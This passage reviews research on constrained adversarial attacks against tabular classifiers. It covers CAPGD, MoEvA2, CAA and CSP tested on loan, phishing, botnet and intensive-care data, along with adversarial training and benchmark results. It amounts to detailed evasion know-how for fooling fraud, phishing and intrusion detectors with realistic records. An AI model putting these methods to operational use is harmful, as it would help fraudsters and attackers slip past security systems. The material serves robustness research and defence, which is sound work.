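In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues suspected that C-PGD failed because its step size followed a fixed schedule, it did not adjust to the search's progress, it did not check the constraints between iterations, and it always started from the original record. CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive PGD) addresses all four problems and takes its step-size rule from a 2020 image attack by Croce and Hein.

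CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget. The original is feasible but may lie in an area where every small change either breaks a rule or fails to raise the loss. A random start may avoid such an area.

At each iteration, CAPGD first computes a provisional record z by taking a step of size η along the gradient of the penalised loss L, which is the loss minus the penalties:

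z = Π( x^(k) + η · ∇L(x^(k)) )

It then combines this step with the previous change to the record. This is called momentum:

x^(k+1) = R( Π( x^(k) + 0.75 (z − x^(k)) + 0.25 (x^(k) − x^(k−1)) ) )

Suppose the last iteration raised a loan from 10,000 to 10,800, and the next gradient step would raise it to 12,400. CAPGD adds three quarters of the new 1,600 increase and a quarter of the previous 800, which gives 12,200. The repair then sets the instalment to 405.21. If the gradient step had instead lowered the loan by 1,600, the new amount would have been 9,800. Momentum therefore speeds up the search when successive steps go in the same direction and slows it when they go in opposite directions.

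The step size η starts at twice the budget, enough to cross the whole permitted region. CAPGD reviews it at checkpoints, which come after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in a run of ten. It halves the step in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the penalised loss.
- The best penalised loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and CAPGD did not halve the step there.

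At the first checkpoint, for example, all three steps must have raised the penalised loss, because two out of three is only 67%.

CAPGD returns the record with the highest penalised loss it has found, which is not always a successful one. Suppose a two-class model misclassifies any record with a loss above 0.69. One record has a loss of 0.8 and no penalty, so it fools the model and satisfies the constraints. A later record has a loss of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.3, for a penalised loss of 1.2. CAPGD keeps the later record, and the attack counts as a failure because that record breaks a constraint.

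### Four datasets and two older attacks

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD on four datasets and, in each, attacked only records from the class an attacker would want to disguise.

| Dataset | Records | Columns | Attacked class | Relational constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 11,430 web addresses | 63 | phishing (50%) | 14 |
| LCLD | 1,220,092 Lending Club loans | 28 | not repaid (20%) | 10 |
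| CTU | 198,128 network traffic records | 756 | botnet (0.7%) | 360 |
| WiDS | 91,713 intensive-care patients | 186 | died (8.6%) | 30 |

URL has seven linear rules, such as a limit on the length of the host name, and seven if-then rules, like the one about slashes. WiDS has only linear rules.

The experiments covered five kinds of neural network, each trained on every dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that weighs the columns against one another. RLN learns how strongly to limit each of its weights, STG learns which columns to use, and VIME learns partly from unlabelled records.

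The comparison included C-PGD and LowProFool, a 2019 gradient attack that accounts for each column's importance but does not handle categories or relational constraints. All attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest robust accuracy across the five networks.

| Dataset | No attack | LowProFool | C-PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 92.5–94.4% | 92.5–94.4% | 88.5–93.3% | 10.9–72.6% |
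| LCLD | 66.4–69.5% | 66.4–69.2% | 66.4–69.5% | 0.2–55.5% |
| CTU | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% | 95.1–97.8% |
| WiDS | 72.3–79.7% | 72.3–79.7% | 71.5–77.5% | 10.2–65.1% |

CAPGD found feasible adversarial examples for 6,597 records on which both other attacks failed. It also succeeded on all 132 records where C-PGD did and all three where LowProFool did. The totals cover all the networks, so the same loan can count up to five times. A record counts as a success if the attack worked with any of five random seeds, which favours an attack with a random start.

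The 2024 comparison also put C-PGD at a disadvantage by running it for only ten iterations, compared with 1,000 in 2021. C-PGD's step size starts at a tenth of the budget and falls tenfold at fixed intervals, each lasting a seventh of the run. In 2021, the first step size lasted for 142 iterations. In 2024, rounding made each interval a single iteration, so the step fell from 0.05 to 0.005 to 0.0005, and the search almost stopped after its first move. This may explain why C-PGD did not measurably reduce accuracy on any loan network in 2024, despite a larger budget than in 2021.

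Simonetto and colleagues also removed parts of CAPGD one at a time. The table shows TabNet's robust accuracy against each version, so a higher figure means a weaker attack.

| Version | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAPGD | 19.3% | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| No repair at each iteration | 19.2% | 30.4% | 10.1% |
| No start from the original record | 27.6% | 33.1% | 20.7% |
| No random start | 29.7% | 10.8% | 17.5% |
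| No adaptive step size | 34.4% | 7.3% | 42.3% |

Repair made a difference only on the loan data. This makes sense for the URL data, because CAPGD repairs only equations and the published example constraints for that dataset are inequalities and if-then rules. Removing one of the starting points also halves the number of attempts, which may account for part of the effect of removing it. The researchers did not test a version without momentum, so momentum's contribution is unknown.

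### Why CAPGD fails on botnet traffic

CAPGD did not succeed on a single CTU record. To find out why, Simonetto and colleagues divided the 360 relational constraints into four groups:

- One equation requires two sums over a total of 90 columns to match, because both represent the number of packets sent.
- A second equation does the same for packets received.
- Thirty-four rules limit the average packet to 1,500 bytes.
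- The remaining 324 are inequalities between statistics for each port and direction, such as a minimum that cannot exceed a maximum.

They then imposed some of the rules and ignored the rest. The table shows robust accuracy for three networks. TabTransformer and STG stayed above 94% throughout.

| Rules imposed | RLN | TabNet | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 97.8% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Only the equation for packets sent | 97.8% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
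| Only the equation for packets received | 97.8% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Only the 34 packet-size limits | 75.3% | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Only the 324 inequalities | 97.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| Half of the inequalities | 94.9% | 84.5% | 93.2% |
| A tenth of the inequalities | 85.2% | 43.0% | 11.3% |

A single equation made CAPGD fail completely, so conflicts among hundreds of penalties cannot be the only cause of failure. CAPGD probably failed here because its repair procedure works only on equations with a single column on the left, and both sides of this equation are sums. It therefore has to rely on the penalty, which rarely makes an equation hold exactly.

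An attacker could solve the equation for one column, so that it equals the other sum minus the remaining columns in its own sum. CAPGD could then repair that column if it is mutable and its new value is permitted. Simonetto and colleagues do not report trying this.

Rewriting the equations would still leave the 324 inequalities, which alone were enough to stop CAPGD almost entirely. If each inequality held with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all 324 would hold only about 4% of the time. Many may also have no slack. For example, the minimum and maximum are both 0 on a port without traffic, so increasing only the minimum violates the inequality. The penalty can't steer the attack away from such a violation beforehand because its slope is zero until the violation occurs.

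### Categories within a budget of 0.5

Simonetto and colleagues chose the ℓ2 norm because they consider it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. But the budget may have prevented their attacks from changing any category.

In 2021, they gave the largest possible distance between two loans as 6.86. This is the square root of 47, the number of inputs after one-hot encoding, so each one-hot entry must run from 0 to 1 like any other column. Changing a loan's purpose then moves it by 1.41, seven times the loan budget of 0.2. The 394 loans on which C-PGD succeeded must therefore have kept their original categories.

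The 2024 paper does not specify how it scales one-hot entries. If it uses the same scale, a budget of 0.5 also rules out every change of category or loan term. CAPGD's success on the loans would then come entirely from changes to other columns, and would not show whether the attack can handle categories.

### Later versions of the attack

Researchers have since used CAPGD against tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and classify new records using labelled examples supplied alongside those records. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) still converts rules into penalties.

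*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) kept the momentum and the adaptive steps but dropped the repair. The attacker queries the foundation model, trains a small neural network to imitate its probabilities, attacks that network for 50 steps, and submits the altered records to the foundation model. The attack may change every column, as long as the record stays within a set distance of the original and each value stays within its column's range. The results therefore count misclassified records whether or not they satisfy the constraints between columns.

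*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, August 2025) presents a different approach, an algorithm called Tabular Constraint Guaranteed Evasion (TCGE), which applies the largest change that an existing attack can make without breaking a rule. For example, if a borrower has 18 open accounts out of 20 and an attack tries to add five, such a limit would allow only two.

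Limiting each column separately isn't enough when columns such as the amount and the instalment have to change together. TCGE handles these dependencies, as well as linear and non-linear rules. Alhussien and colleagues added it to several existing attacks in four domains, including attacks with and without access to the model's internals. They report that it added little running time and was faster and more effective than a specialised attack for constrained tables.

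They also describe the resulting records as guaranteed to be both valid and evasive. An algorithm can guarantee validity by never breaking a rule, but it can't guarantee evasion for every record, because no adversarial example exists when the classifier is right about every feasible record within the budget.

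## Evolutionary search and its combination with gradients

CAPGD failed on every botnet record, probably because following a gradient almost never makes two long sums exactly equal. Simonetto and colleagues introduced MoEvA2 (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack) alongside C-PGD in their 2021 framework. It makes random changes to many copies of a record, keeps the most promising results and changes those again, without using gradients.

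### How MoEvA2 searches

MoEvA2 scores each candidate record on three quantities and tries to make all of them small:

- the model's probability for the class the attacker wants to escape, such as "default"
- the distance from the original record
- the total penalty for broken rules

A candidate succeeds if the probability is below the classifier's threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is zero.

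The first population consists entirely of copies of the original record. Each round, or generation, then has three steps:

1. Crossover combines pairs of parents by swapping a stretch of columns between them.
2. Mutation randomly changes some of the children's columns, but keeps each value within its range and leaves immutable columns alone.
3. Selection adds the children to the population and decides which candidates survive.

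Crossover copies each value from one of the parents, so it keeps every feature within its allowed range, but it can violate a relation between features. Suppose one parent is the original loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 332.14, and the other is a loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 298.93. A child that takes both values from the same parent is consistent, but one that combines the smaller amount with the larger instalment has a penalty of 33.21.

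Selection depends on dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three quantities and better on at least one. The table shows three altered versions of the 10,000 loan, with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.5.

| Candidate | Amount | Instalment | Probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,600 | 318.86 | 0.55 | 0.0138 | 0 |
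| B | 9,600 | 346.14 | 0.56 | 0.0141 | 27.28 |
| C | 9,000 | 298.93 | 0.48 | 0.0345 | 0 |

A dominates B because it is better on every measure. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C has the lower probability of default but A is closer to the original. C doesn't dominate B, because B is closer to the original than C is. MoEvA2 therefore places A and C in the first group and B in the second, and fills the next generation one group at a time. If a group is too large to fit, MoEvA2 picks candidates from it that differ from each other.

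C-PGD adds the loss and the penalties together, so the balance between them depends on their units. Dominance compares each quantity separately, so measuring the penalty in cents instead of euros would not change which candidate dominates. Units still matter within the total penalty, because it adds up the violations of all the rules.

### Starting from a feasible record

Simonetto and colleagues found in preliminary tests that starting the search from copies of the original record worked better than starting from random records. The original satisfies every rule, so a child that differs from it in a few columns usually satisfies most of them, whereas a random record would have to meet all 360 botnet relations from scratch. The original also has a distance of zero, so no altered record can dominate it.

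A random mutation would rarely satisfy the instalment formula, and MoEvA2 has no repair step. It may therefore succeed mostly by changing columns that don't appear in such equations.

None of these steps needs a gradient. An if-then rule with a flat penalty gives C-PGD no direction, but MoEvA2 only has to check which candidates break the rule. Random forests also lack a useful gradient because their output changes in jumps, and MoEvA2 can still attack them. The model must return a probability, because a class label alone would not show whether a candidate was getting closer to the threshold.

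### Two networks and four forests

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked the loan and botnet networks and four random forests. One forest classified malware, using a dataset of 17,584 programs described by 24,222 columns. The search ran for 1,000 generations on the botnet data and 100 on the other datasets.

| Classifier | Data | Misclassified | Misclassified and feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
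| Neural network | Loans | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Neural network | Botnet | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | Loans | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Random forest | Botnet | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Random forest | Malware | 100% | 39.30% |
| Random forest | Web addresses | 32.06% | 31.89% |

An older attack that ignores the rules succeeded on 8.50% of the web addresses and on nothing else in the forest experiments.

MoEvA2 could change every prediction of the malware forest, though often not with a feasible record, and it seldom changed the botnet forest's predictions at all. Many small mutations leave a forest's output unchanged, which gives the search little guidance, so the lower success rates don't prove that forests are safer than networks. An integer program could determine whether feasible attacks exist where MoEvA2 found none.

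MoEvA2's success rate also depends on how many generations the search runs. On the botnet network, it succeeded on 12.92% of records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and all of them after 1,000. On the loan network, it succeeded on 95.45% after only 50.

Retraining the models on MoEvA2's adversarial examples protected some much more than others. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0.8% on the botnet network, from 41.51% to 3.90% on the loan forest, from 97.48% to 85.20% on the loan network, and only from 39.30% to 37.69% on the malware forest. On the loan network, retraining mainly slowed the search, which took about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84%, compared with 12 before.

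### Gradient first, search second

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, runs CAPGD on every record and then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. MoEvA2 starts from the original record, not from CAPGD's failed attempt. This saves time because CAPGD handles the easy records in a few seconds.

The experiments used the same four datasets, five kinds of neural network, five random seeds and distance budget as the CAPGD tests. MoEvA2 ran for 100 generations of 100 children each, or about 10,000 model evaluations per record. The table shows robust accuracy under CAA.

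| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 8.9% | 10.8% | 49.5% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| LCLD (loans) | 7.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 0.4% |
| CTU (botnet) | 95.3% | 94.0% | 40.8% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| WiDS (intensive care) | 45.9% | 60.9% | 50.3% | 63.8% | 5.3% |

CAA tries both CAPGD and MoEvA2, so it should do at least as well as either one. Their small overlap on hard records is more informative. CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where the other attacks in the comparison failed, and MoEvA2 on 953. All successes on CTU came from MoEvA2, but CAPGD was stronger on every WiDS network, despite being far faster.

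CAA runs faster when CAPGD leaves fewer records for MoEvA2 to attack. Against RLN on the loan data, CAPGD left almost none, and CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MoEvA2 alone. On CTU, CAPGD never succeeded, so running it first only added time.

### The comparison with best-first search

Simonetto and colleagues also tested BF*, a best-first search based on the graph attacks by Kulynych, Kireev and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy and running time for five of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

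| Network and dataset | BF* | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, WiDS | 73.1%, 10,472 s | 13.9%, 77 s | 5.3%, 25 s |
| RLN, LCLD | 38.9%, 147 s | 0.8%, 50 s | 0.0%, 10 s |
| STG, LCLD | 53.0%, 191 s | 55.4%, 60 s | 53.6%, 57 s |
| VIME, URL | 92.2%, 32 s | 56.5%, 70 s | 49.5%, 51 s |
| RLN, CTU | 97.5%, 12 s | 94.0%, 98 s | 94.0%, 112 s |

CAA was up to 418 times faster than BF*, with the largest difference against TabNet on WiDS. BF* did slightly better than CAA only once, against STG on the loan data, and took 3.4 times as long. BF* was faster in three of the 20 cases, but in those it lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

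BF* didn't support relations between columns and stopped after 100 iterations, so the comparison doesn't show that graph search is weak in general. A graph whose edges changed the amount and the instalment together would have avoided many infeasible records.

### More generations on the botnet data

After the standard 100 generations, four of the five CTU networks still classified some attacked records correctly, and three of them seemed almost unaffected. Simonetto and colleagues then varied the length of the search.

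| Network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

RLN's 94.0% was therefore due to a short search rather than a robust model. TabTransformer and STG may be robust, or a better attack might succeed against them. In the appendix to their benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues report the same precision (98.2%) and recall (95.3%) for both networks on CTU, which suggests that both rely on the same few columns. If those are among the 324 columns that an attacker cannot change, a longer search would not help.

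The attack also clearly missed some adversarial examples on the loan data. Raising the distance budget from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 2.2% to 7.1% for TabTransformer and from 38.5% to 48.9% for STG. Every record within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a perfect attack could not have produced higher robust accuracy at the larger budget.

### Adversarial training and models that stop working

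Simonetto and colleagues also trained each network on adversarial examples from PGD and attacked it again with CAA. They measured "clean accuracy" only on the class they attacked, such as phishing addresses or bad loans, so it is recall, the share of that class that the model correctly flags. A model can raise its recall by flagging nearly every input.

The benchmark's appendix also gives accuracy over both classes and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which can be used to check for this. An MCC of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than chance. Each cell shows the value before and after adversarial training.

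| Network and dataset | Recall | Robust accuracy (CAA) | Overall accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, LCLD | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 65.6% → 79.9% | 0.262 → 0.000 |
| TabNet, CTU | 96.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 99.9% → 99.3% | 0.959 → 0.035 |
| TabNet, URL | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% | 0.892 → 0.495 |
| STG, LCLD | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 64.6% → 78.8% | 0.245 → 0.170 |
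| RLN, LCLD | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 64.1% → 62.8% | 0.255 → 0.245 |

After training, TabNet approved every loan and missed almost all botnet traffic. Its robust accuracy on those datasets is uninformative because there were almost no correct rejections or detections to attack. Overall accuracy hides this failure because approval is the correct decision for 80% of the loans, and over 99% of the traffic is not from botnets.

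TabNet's 91.8% on URL is misleading in the opposite direction. The trained network caught nearly every phishing address, but its precision was only 62.6%. The dataset has equal numbers of phishing and legitimate addresses, so the network must also have flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones.

The result for RLN on the loan data is much better, because robust accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and the other figures hardly changed. VIME's robust accuracy on the same data rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%.

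### Over 200 models in TabularBench

TabularBench, the 2024 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, used CAA to test over 200 models on five datasets, the fifth being the malware data. The models differed in architecture, in whether they had adversarial training, and in whether their training data included synthetic records.

No source of synthetic records worked best in every case. The simplest, Cutmix, takes a random half of the columns from one record and the rest from another of the same class. This can pair one loan's amount with another's instalment, but Cutmix still gave the best robust accuracy in seven of 20 combinations of network and dataset.

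Another method, CTGAN, ranks best in the benchmark on unaltered data, but this ranking again reflects recall. On the loan data, adding CTGAN records raised STG's recall from 66.0% to 84.1% but lowered its accuracy from 64.6% to 50.3%. MCC fell for all five loan networks.

For models with standard training, robustness to attacks that violate the data's constraints did not predict robustness to attacks that satisfy them. A bank that used unconstrained attacks to compare models could therefore choose one that is vulnerable to constrained attacks.

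A search of only 100 generations over 24,222 columns is not enough to show that all the malware networks are completely robust, as Simonetto and colleagues describe them. RLN also looked robust on CTU after 100 generations, and in 2021 MoEvA2 succeeded on 39.30% of records against the malware forest with a smaller distance budget.

### Filtering afterwards or obeying the rules throughout

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters at what point an attack applies the rules. They ran CAPGD against a neural network in three ways. The first ignored the rules during the attack and discarded infeasible records at the end. The second enforced certain rules after every step, such as the instalment formula for loans or valid one-hot categories for payments. The third also froze the columns an attacker cannot change. The table shows the average number of feasible records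 whose prediction changed.

| Dataset | Filter at the end | Restore rules at each step | Also freeze columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Filtering made the loan network look almost perfectly safe, although the same budget allowed thousands of changed predictions from feasible records. Freezing columns increased the number of these for loans. But only 73.2% of the changed predictions in the second version came from feasible records, so the total, including infeasible records, was about 2,829, nearly the same as in the third. Freezing the lender's columns therefore stopped the attack from breaking rules that involve those columns, but didn't make the network easier to fool.

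On IEEE-CIS, freezing columns nearly eliminated the attack, probably because the model relies on columns that a fraudster cannot reach.

The counts include changed predictions in either direction, so some may be for good loans that the network began to flag. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset and three random seeds, and left MoEvA2 and CAA to future work. Their results support enforcing rules during an attack, but don't show what an evolutionary search would have found.

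### Attacks on tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model relies on labelled examples, called its context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAA. Both accept at most 500 columns, which ruled out the botnet and malware data. The table compares their recall before the attack and robust accuracy after it with those of a boosted-tree model (XGBoost), a random forest and STG.

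| Model | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models were much more vulnerable than STG and about as vulnerable as XGBoost. CAPGD needs gradients, so only the MoEvA2 half of CAA could run on the tree models, which made the attack on them weaker.

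Search mattered most for TabICL on URL, where CAPGD alone left a robust accuracy of 82.9%. Attacking TabICL directly with CAA lowered this to 20.2%, but CAA still missed some adversarial examples, since those made for RLN lowered TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%. Examples remain feasible when transferred because the feasibility rules don't depend on the model.

The main results assume that the attacker knows the model's entire context. When the attacker had only a tenth of it and built the attack on a copy of the model, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on the loans was 46.0% instead of about 9%.

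The researchers also used the context to defend the model. They replaced the examples in it with adversarial versions that kept their correct labels, and left the model's weights unchanged. On the loan data, this raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2%, while retraining the weights raised it only to 12.0%. The MCC barely changed, from 0.254 to 0.250, so this was not another case of a model that had stopped working.

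*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested its simplified gradient attack on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, using two network traffic datasets. It compared the share of predictions changed by the attack with the share changed by random noise of the same size. On one dataset, the attack on TabPFN-2.5 beat noise by up to 54.3 percentage points. On the other, its lead over noise against TabICL shrank from 35.1 points at the smallest budget to 0.6 at the largest.

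The comparison separates the effect of a well-chosen change from a model's general sensitivity to disturbance. But the attack ignored the rules that relate columns to each other, so the study doesn't show that any of the altered flows could occur on a real network.

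## Rules learned from data and enforced by a logic solver

C-PGD, CAPGD and MoEvA2 all need someone to write down the rules of a dataset before the attack starts. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from the data instead. They then ran an attack that ignored these rules and used a logic solver to correct the altered records so that they followed the rules again. They concluded from the results that constraints make classifiers harder to fool, but later work disputes this conclusion.

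### Deleting every rule that the data break

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant published the learning method in 1984. It starts with every candidate rule of a certain form, goes through the training records one by one, and deletes each candidate that a record violates. The method doesn't need examples of impossible records, which datasets of real loans or network connections don't contain.

Each candidate is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. Suppose a table of network traffic has two columns, protocol and service. Protocol is 0 for TCP or 1 for UDP. Service is A for SSH (remote login), B for DNS (address lookup) or C for NTP (clock synchronisation). The data contain the combinations (0, A), (0, B), (1, B) and (1, C), so SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over both.

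Each candidate clause names one protocol and a set of services, and a record satisfies the clause if it has that protocol or one of those services. The three services form six possible sets, excluding the empty set and the full set. Pairing each set with each of the two protocols gives 12 candidates. For each candidate, the table shows a record that rules it out.

| Services named | Protocol 0, or one of these services | Protocol 1, or one of these services |
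|---|---|---|
| A | deleted by (1, B) | deleted by (0, B) |
| B | deleted by (1, C) | deleted by (0, A) |
| C | deleted by (1, B) | deleted by (0, A) |
| A, B | deleted by (1, C) | survives |
| A, C | deleted by (1, B) | deleted by (0, B) |
| B, C | survives | deleted by (0, A) |

The clause "protocol 0, or service B or C" rejects (1, A), which is SSH over UDP. The clause "protocol 1, or service A or B" rejects (0, C), which is NTP over TCP. Both clauses accept all four observed combinations, so the method has learned exactly the right rules.

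### One value per column

In their experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues let each clause name only one value per column. In the protocol example, this leaves only the first three rows of the table, and the data rule out all six clauses in those rows. No rules remain, so both impossible combinations become acceptable.

They chose this setting to model the least constrained attacker, who has the most records to choose from. Their proof starts with a surviving clause that has one value per column and rejects some record. They add a second value for each column, always one that the rejected record doesn't have. The longer clause is easier to satisfy, so it survives too, and it still rejects the record. Clauses with two values per column therefore reject everything that one-value clauses reject, and sometimes more. The same argument applies to each further value.

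They illustrate this with two columns of four values each, where the data contain four of the 16 combinations.

| Values per column in each clause | Combinations accepted | Accepted but absent from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |

With three values per column, the rules simply memorise the training data.

Sheatsley and colleagues call a set of rules sound if every record it accepts is possible, and complete if it accepts every possible record. The two surviving clauses in the protocol example are both sound and complete because the data include every possible combination. If (1, B) had been missing from the data, the rules would have rejected DNS over UDP, so they would have been sound but not complete. The one-value setting leaves no rules, so it is complete, but it isn't sound because it also accepts the impossible records (0, C) and (1, A).

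The researchers proved that the learned rules are sound if clauses can name up to all but one of a column's values. In their experiments, clauses could name only one value per column, so the proof doesn't apply unless every column has only two values.

The one-value setting also needs much less computation. A column with six values has 62 usable sets of values but only six single values, and these counts multiply across columns. Ben-Tov and colleagues consider the other settings too slow to use in practice.

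### Putting numbers into bins

Clauses can include individual values of a categorical column such as service, but a numerical column such as byte count has too many possible values to list. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore grouped the values of each numerical column into bins with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. A clause then refers to a bin, such as 0.25 to 0.50. If the solver later moves a value to a different bin, the value goes to the top of a lower bin or the bottom of a higher one.

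Rules learned from binned values cannot capture relationships finer than the bin width. Suppose one bin holds all loan amounts from 9,000 to 11,000 and another holds all instalments from 290 to 370. For a 36-month loan of 10,000, the correct instalment of 332.14 and a wrong one of 346.14 fall in the same bin, so the rules treat them identically. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that this matters most for small changes, which attackers prefer.

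Clustering could also take days on a full dataset, although a random 1% of the records was enough to consistently find 16 of the 18 clusters in one dataset.

Learning the rules was fast only because the researchers had first removed most of the columns. Each additional column multiplies the number of candidate clauses. They reduced NSL-KDD, a dataset of network attacks that dates back to 1999, from 41 columns to 11, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They reduced a dataset of 10,000 phishing and legitimate websites from 48 columns to ten and still reached accuracy above 94%. Learning then took 180 seconds on NSL-KDD and seven seconds on the phishing data. The 11 NSL-KDD columns include neither the protocol nor the service, so the experiment could not have learned the rule in the protocol example.

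The method found 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for the phishing data. Some matched what network experts already knew, for example that a rejected connection carries no data. To test whether the rules hold for new records, the researchers also learned them from the training records alone. In the test sets, 1.7% of the NSL-KDD records and 0.45% of the phishing records broke a rule. Real records therefore seldom break the rules, but this test didn't measure how many impossible records the rules let through.

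### Freeing a few columns for the solver

DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is a search algorithm that finds values satisfying a list of clauses. It assigns one value at a time, derives any other values that follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Sheatsley and colleagues used it for projection, keeping most columns of an infeasible record as the attack had left them and using DPLL to find new values for the rest.

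They counted how many clauses each column's value satisfied and freed the 20% of columns with the lowest counts. With 10 or 11 columns, that is at most two. Freeing more columns makes the solver more likely to find a feasible record, but also more likely to undo the misclassification.

Suppose an attack changes (0, A) to (1, A), which is SSH over UDP. If DPLL may change only the service, it must choose B or C, and the record becomes DNS or NTP over UDP. If it may change only the protocol, the only solution is the original record, (0, A), which undoes the attack. Like Gurobi after PGD, DPLL has no access to the classifier, so it cannot favour a repair that keeps the record misclassified.

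The researchers also limited each column to values seen in the record's class. For instance, if all the denial-of-service attacks in the data have packet rates between 0.75 and 1 after rescaling, an altered attack's packet rate must stay in that range. The limit is meant to keep the record a real attack, but it also leaves the attacker fewer options, independently of the learned rules.

### Changing one column at a time

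PGD changes many columns at once, and letting the solver reassign two of them is often not enough to satisfy the learned rules. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore designed Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), which changes one column per step and uses DPLL at the end to fix any remaining rule violations.

CSP first picks a class that it wants the classifier to choose. For each column i, let a be the slope of the target class's score and b the sum of the slopes of all the other scores. The column's saliency is then:

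S_i = 0 if a and b have the same sign, and a · |b| otherwise

CSP picks the column with the largest absolute saliency, |S_i|, then increases its value if S_i is positive and decreases it if S_i is negative. The table shows an invented example in which the target class is harmless traffic.

| Column | a | b | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.12 |
| Error rate | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
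| Bytes received | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

CSP increases the bytes sent. The target class's score rises fastest with the bytes received, but increasing them would also raise the other classes' scores, so CSP ignores that column. After each step, it recalculates all the saliencies and may choose the same column again.

CSP adapts an older attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA). JSMA must be set to either increase or decrease values, whereas CSP can do either at each step.

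### The case that constraints protect models

Sheatsley and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset and attacked the test records with PGD and CSP. Each step changed a numerical column by 0.01, and both attacks kept categories valid throughout.

Up to 82% of PGD's records broke the learned rules, and after more than ten steps the share was at least 60% on both datasets. At most 10% of CSP's records broke a rule after ten steps. DPLL repaired nearly all of CSP's records but failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing records.

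Enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of model accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data. The researchers concluded that constrained domains are "inherently more robust" than unconstrained ones such as images. They gave the attacker the loosest rules their method could learn, so they expected stricter rules to make attacks even harder.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the same kind of one-value rules on the same phishing dataset, but with their own attack, CaFA, which adapts its steps to each type of column before it calls a solver. Of CaFA's altered records, 87.6% satisfied the rules and fooled the classifier, compared with at most 60% in the original study.

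Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran a tuned version of PGD and tested both attacks on two other datasets: Bank, which records the results of a bank's marketing calls, and the Adult census data. The table shows the feasible success rate before and after the solver's repair.

| Dataset | Tuned PGD | CaFA |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 3.3% → 67.1% | 77.7% → 87.6% |
| Bank | 54.3% → 26.9% | 68.2% → 87.8% |
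| Adult | 24.5% → 51.2% | 79.9% → 83.2% |

CaFA relied less on the solver because most of its records already satisfied the rules. On the Bank dataset, the solver halved PGD's success rate but raised CaFA's by almost 20 percentage points. PGD's rate may have fallen because the solver also had to restore whole numbers and valid categories. The effect of enforcing rules depends heavily on the records given to the solver.

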